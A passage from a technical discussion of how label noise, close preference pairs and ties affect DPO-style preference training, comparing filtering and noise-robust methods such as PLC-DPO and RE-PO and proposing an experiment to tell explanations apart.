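This limit rules out repairing fine distinctions one label at a time, but a policy can still learn a close preference from the majority of many labels, even when the wrong ones can't be identified. rDPO also corrects for flips on average without identifying individual ones.

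### What happens when training favors close pairs

Chittepu and colleagues found that DPO-PoP-iter ordered more close pairs correctly than DPO-PoP-random but won less often. To separate close pairs from clear ones, they calculated accuracy for each value of m on all test pairs whose scores differed by at most m, and again on all pairs whose scores differed by at least m. Their result doesn't fit well with the idea that a good policy improves mainly through fine distinctions, because better accuracy on close pairs should then improve its writing.

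A second benchmark, AlpacaEval 2, ranked the methods in the same order. Win rates adjusted for response length were 14.2% for DPO-PoP-random, 12.3% for DPO-PoP-iter and 11.7% for plain DPO, though the last two are too close to separate.

Chittepu and colleagues suggest that DPO-PoP-iter overfits weak preferences, which are noisy. They also derive a bound on the test error of a classifier that must reach a different margin on each training example. The bound grows with

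√( Σ 1/mᵢ² )

where mᵢ is the required margin for comparison i. A comparison with a margin of 0.5 adds 4 to the sum, and one with a margin of 5 adds 0.04. Close pairs are therefore costly in the same inverse-square way as in the sample-size formula. Here, though, the cost is an argument for leaving them out.

DPO-PoP-iter gained accuracy on close pairs at the expense of clear pairs, so the comparison doesn't prove that close pairs are worthless. A simpler method weights each pair's loss by its score difference, which gives the closest pairs almost no influence. In the main experiment, it did slightly better than plain DPO in both accuracy and win rate. In a smaller experiment with 5,000 comparisons, it raised accuracy from 62.8% to 64.0%, and its win rate was 50.7%, which is indistinguishable from an even split. Nearly ignoring the closest pairs therefore didn't visibly lower the win rate.

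These policies learned from labels without injected flips, so the results show how useful close pairs are in ordinary data, but not how added noise affects them.

Wen and colleagues provide some evidence for the explanation. They found that, for policies tuned by reinforcement learning, a reward model's accuracy predicted policy quality best on pairs of high-ranked and middling responses. Distinctions near the top of the quality range therefore seem to matter more for such policies. But the two responses in such a pair can be far apart in quality, so the finding concerns where a pair lies on the quality scale, not how close its responses are.

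### Errors concentrated on close pairs

The stochastic noise that Gao and colleagues tested fell mainly on close pairs, yet it had about the same effect on win rate as random noise at every noise rate. If fine distinctions mattered most, the stochastic noise should have lowered win rate more.

An error on a close pair therefore did about as much harm as an error elsewhere, at least for these policies. Comparing them with the reference policy may have hidden a difference, because a tuned policy can beat the reference by learning coarse distinctions alone. Fine distinctions should matter more against a clean-label policy that has already learned the coarse ones.

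### Removing the close pairs

Gao and colleagues also tried discarding close pairs before training. They defined the confidence of a pair as σ(difference in gold scores) and kept only pairs above a threshold. A threshold of 0.5 keeps everything, while 0.8 requires a score difference of at least 1.39. Each 0.1 increase in the threshold removed almost another 20% of the pairs, and a threshold of 0.8 removed more than half of them. They did not replace the discarded pairs.

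Filtering at a threshold of 0.8 raised win rate significantly under stochastic and Gaussian noise, at every noise rate and on both tasks. Filtering didn't help under random noise. A threshold of 0.99 lowered win rate under all three kinds of noise because too little data remained.

The policies improved after the filter removed exactly the pairs that contain the fine distinctions, which is hard to reconcile with the finest-distinctions explanation. But at least under stochastic noise, close pairs are also the most often mislabeled, so removing them removes noise as well as detail. At a 10% noise rate, a summary pair that only just passes the 0.8 threshold has a 3% chance of a wrong label, and clearer pairs have less, so the filter reduces the noise rate from 10% to below 3%.

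Cleaner labels don't fully account for the gain, however. By the formula for effective sample size, n comparisons with 10% random flips are worth 0.64n clean ones, and they should be worth more if the errors are concentrated in some of the pairs. Fewer than half the comparisons remained after filtering, so they were worth less than 0.5n even if every label was right. By this measure, filtering should have hurt at 10% noise, but it helped. One possible reason is that DPO initially gives every pair equal weight, so a barely better response influences the policy as much as a much better one. Close pairs then dilute the influence of pairs that would improve the policy more, even when the close pairs are labeled correctly.

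The filter also helped at 40% noise, where it could clean the labels much less. At that noise level, a summary pair at the threshold still had a 41% chance of being mislabeled.

Random noise makes it easier to separate the effect of losing detail from the effect of removing errors. Random flips affect all pairs equally, so discarding close pairs removes detail without changing the noise rate. If that detail were essential, discarding it should have lowered the win rate. Gao and colleagues report no improvement from filtering under random noise, and they describe a general loss only at very high thresholds. Even a moderate loss would be hard to interpret, because discarding half of any dataset may weaken the policy. The experiment would need a control that discards the same number of pairs at random.

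Developers also can't copy this filter exactly, because it used the gold reward model's own scores. The same model later judged the policies, so training kept the pairs whose two responses the judge scored most differently. A real filter has to estimate how close two responses are from imperfect scores, and it will make mistakes.

Cho and colleagues object to discarding any suspicious pairs. Among the methods that do so, they cite *Principled data selection for alignment* (Chengqian Gao and colleagues, 2025), which is about difficult examples. They argue that a reversed pair still contains useful information if the model recognizes the reversal. This argument is weaker for close pairs, because a model usually can't recognize that they are reversed.

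### Pairs with no better response

A tie is the closest possible pair. Cho and colleagues replaced up to 30% of the UltraFeedback training pairs with pairs of responses that had equal scores, and randomly marked one response in each as preferred. They trained plain DPO, PLC-DPO and RE-PO (another noise-resistant method) on the same altered data. This table shows win rates against the plain DPO policy trained on the same data, averaged over three sets of prompts.

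| Share of ties | PLC-DPO | RE-PO |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 58.3 | 46.8 |
| 5% | 60.7 | 45.1 |
| 10% | 59.7 | 44.9 |
| 20% | 64.4 | 51.3 |
| 30% | 68.5 | 51.6 |

The changes at 5% and 10% are too small to distinguish from chance. One of the three sets has only 80 prompts, which gives each average a standard error of about two points. At 30% ties, PLC-DPO's lead over plain DPO grows from 8.3 points to 18.5, and RE-PO moves from slightly behind to slightly ahead. Plain DPO probably got worse, but the test has no fixed opponent, so it doesn't measure the decline directly.

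The added pairs are ties, so they contain no fine distinctions whose loss could cause the damage. A random label on a tie carries no signal, so making 30% of the pairs ties reduces the average signal to 70% of its strength, as randomly flipping 15% of the labels would. Plain DPO also trains the policy to fit the arbitrary labels. Meaningless labels on very close pairs can therefore weaken a policy, which is another reason removing close pairs might help.

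Avoiding such labels seems to account for only part of PLC-DPO's advantage on ordinary data. Cho and colleagues retrained the 1.5-billion-parameter model without the part of the loss that discourages large margins on likely ties. Its average win rate over four sets of prompts fell from 59.0% to 57.6%. Removing the part that reverses suspected flips lowered it to 51.6%. Each version had only one training run, so the smaller difference could be due to chance.

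PLC-DPO was not especially good at recognizing ties either. A version trained on the original data gave injected ties an average tie weight of 0.094, compared with 0.084 for other pairs. On MultiPref, a dataset with several human labels per comparison, the weight rose from 0.081 for unanimous pairs to 0.100 for pairs on which "tie" was the most common label. Annotators were unanimous on only 4,413 of the 10,461 pairs, so disputed or close comparisons are common in human data.

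### An experiment that could decide

A direct test would flip the same number of labels in two training sets, among close pairs in one and clear pairs in the other. With 20,000 comparisons, an experimenter could reverse 2,000 labels in the closest third or 2,000 in the clearest third. Either choice flips 30% of the labels in that third, which leaves the correct label in the majority. A third training set with 2,000 random flips would allow comparison with earlier studies.

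A gold reward model should supply the original labels, because human labels on close pairs are already nearly random. With human labels, equal numbers of flips would not do equal damage to close and clear pairs. Flipping 30% of the labels lowers the share favoring the better response from 55% to 52% on a close pair, but from 95% to 68% on a clear one.

The experimenter would train several policies per condition and compare each with the clean-label policy on at least 2,000 prompts. They would also measure accuracy separately for close, middling and clear test pairs, and each policy's distance from the reference policy. If the finest-distinctions explanation is right, flips on close pairs should lower accuracy mainly on close pairs, barely change overall accuracy, and lower win rate at least as much as flips on clear pairs do. If shrunken margins are the cause, flips on clear pairs should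 do more damage, because most of the large margins arise there. Another version of the experiment that deletes the 2,000 close pairs instead of flipping their labels would separate the loss of detail from the harm of wrong labels.

None of the experiments discussed so far has this design. Gao and colleagues compared errors concentrated on close pairs with errors spread evenly, but they did not concentrate errors on clear pairs or report accuracy by margin. Cho and colleagues reported how PLC-DPO scored the hard pairs whose labels they reversed, but not the quality of the resulting policies' responses.

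The clear-pair simulation by Luo and colleagues comes closest to testing this. When they flipped 5% or 10% of the labels, all on pairs with a true margin of at least 3.5, the direction of plain DPO's weights was off by 8.6°, compared with 4.5° for a fit to the correct labels. If the features are symmetric, DPO misorders about 4.8% of pairs instead of 2.5%. The simulation has no matching condition with flips on close pairs. It also can't measure win rate, because it estimates only the weights of a preference model and has no policy.
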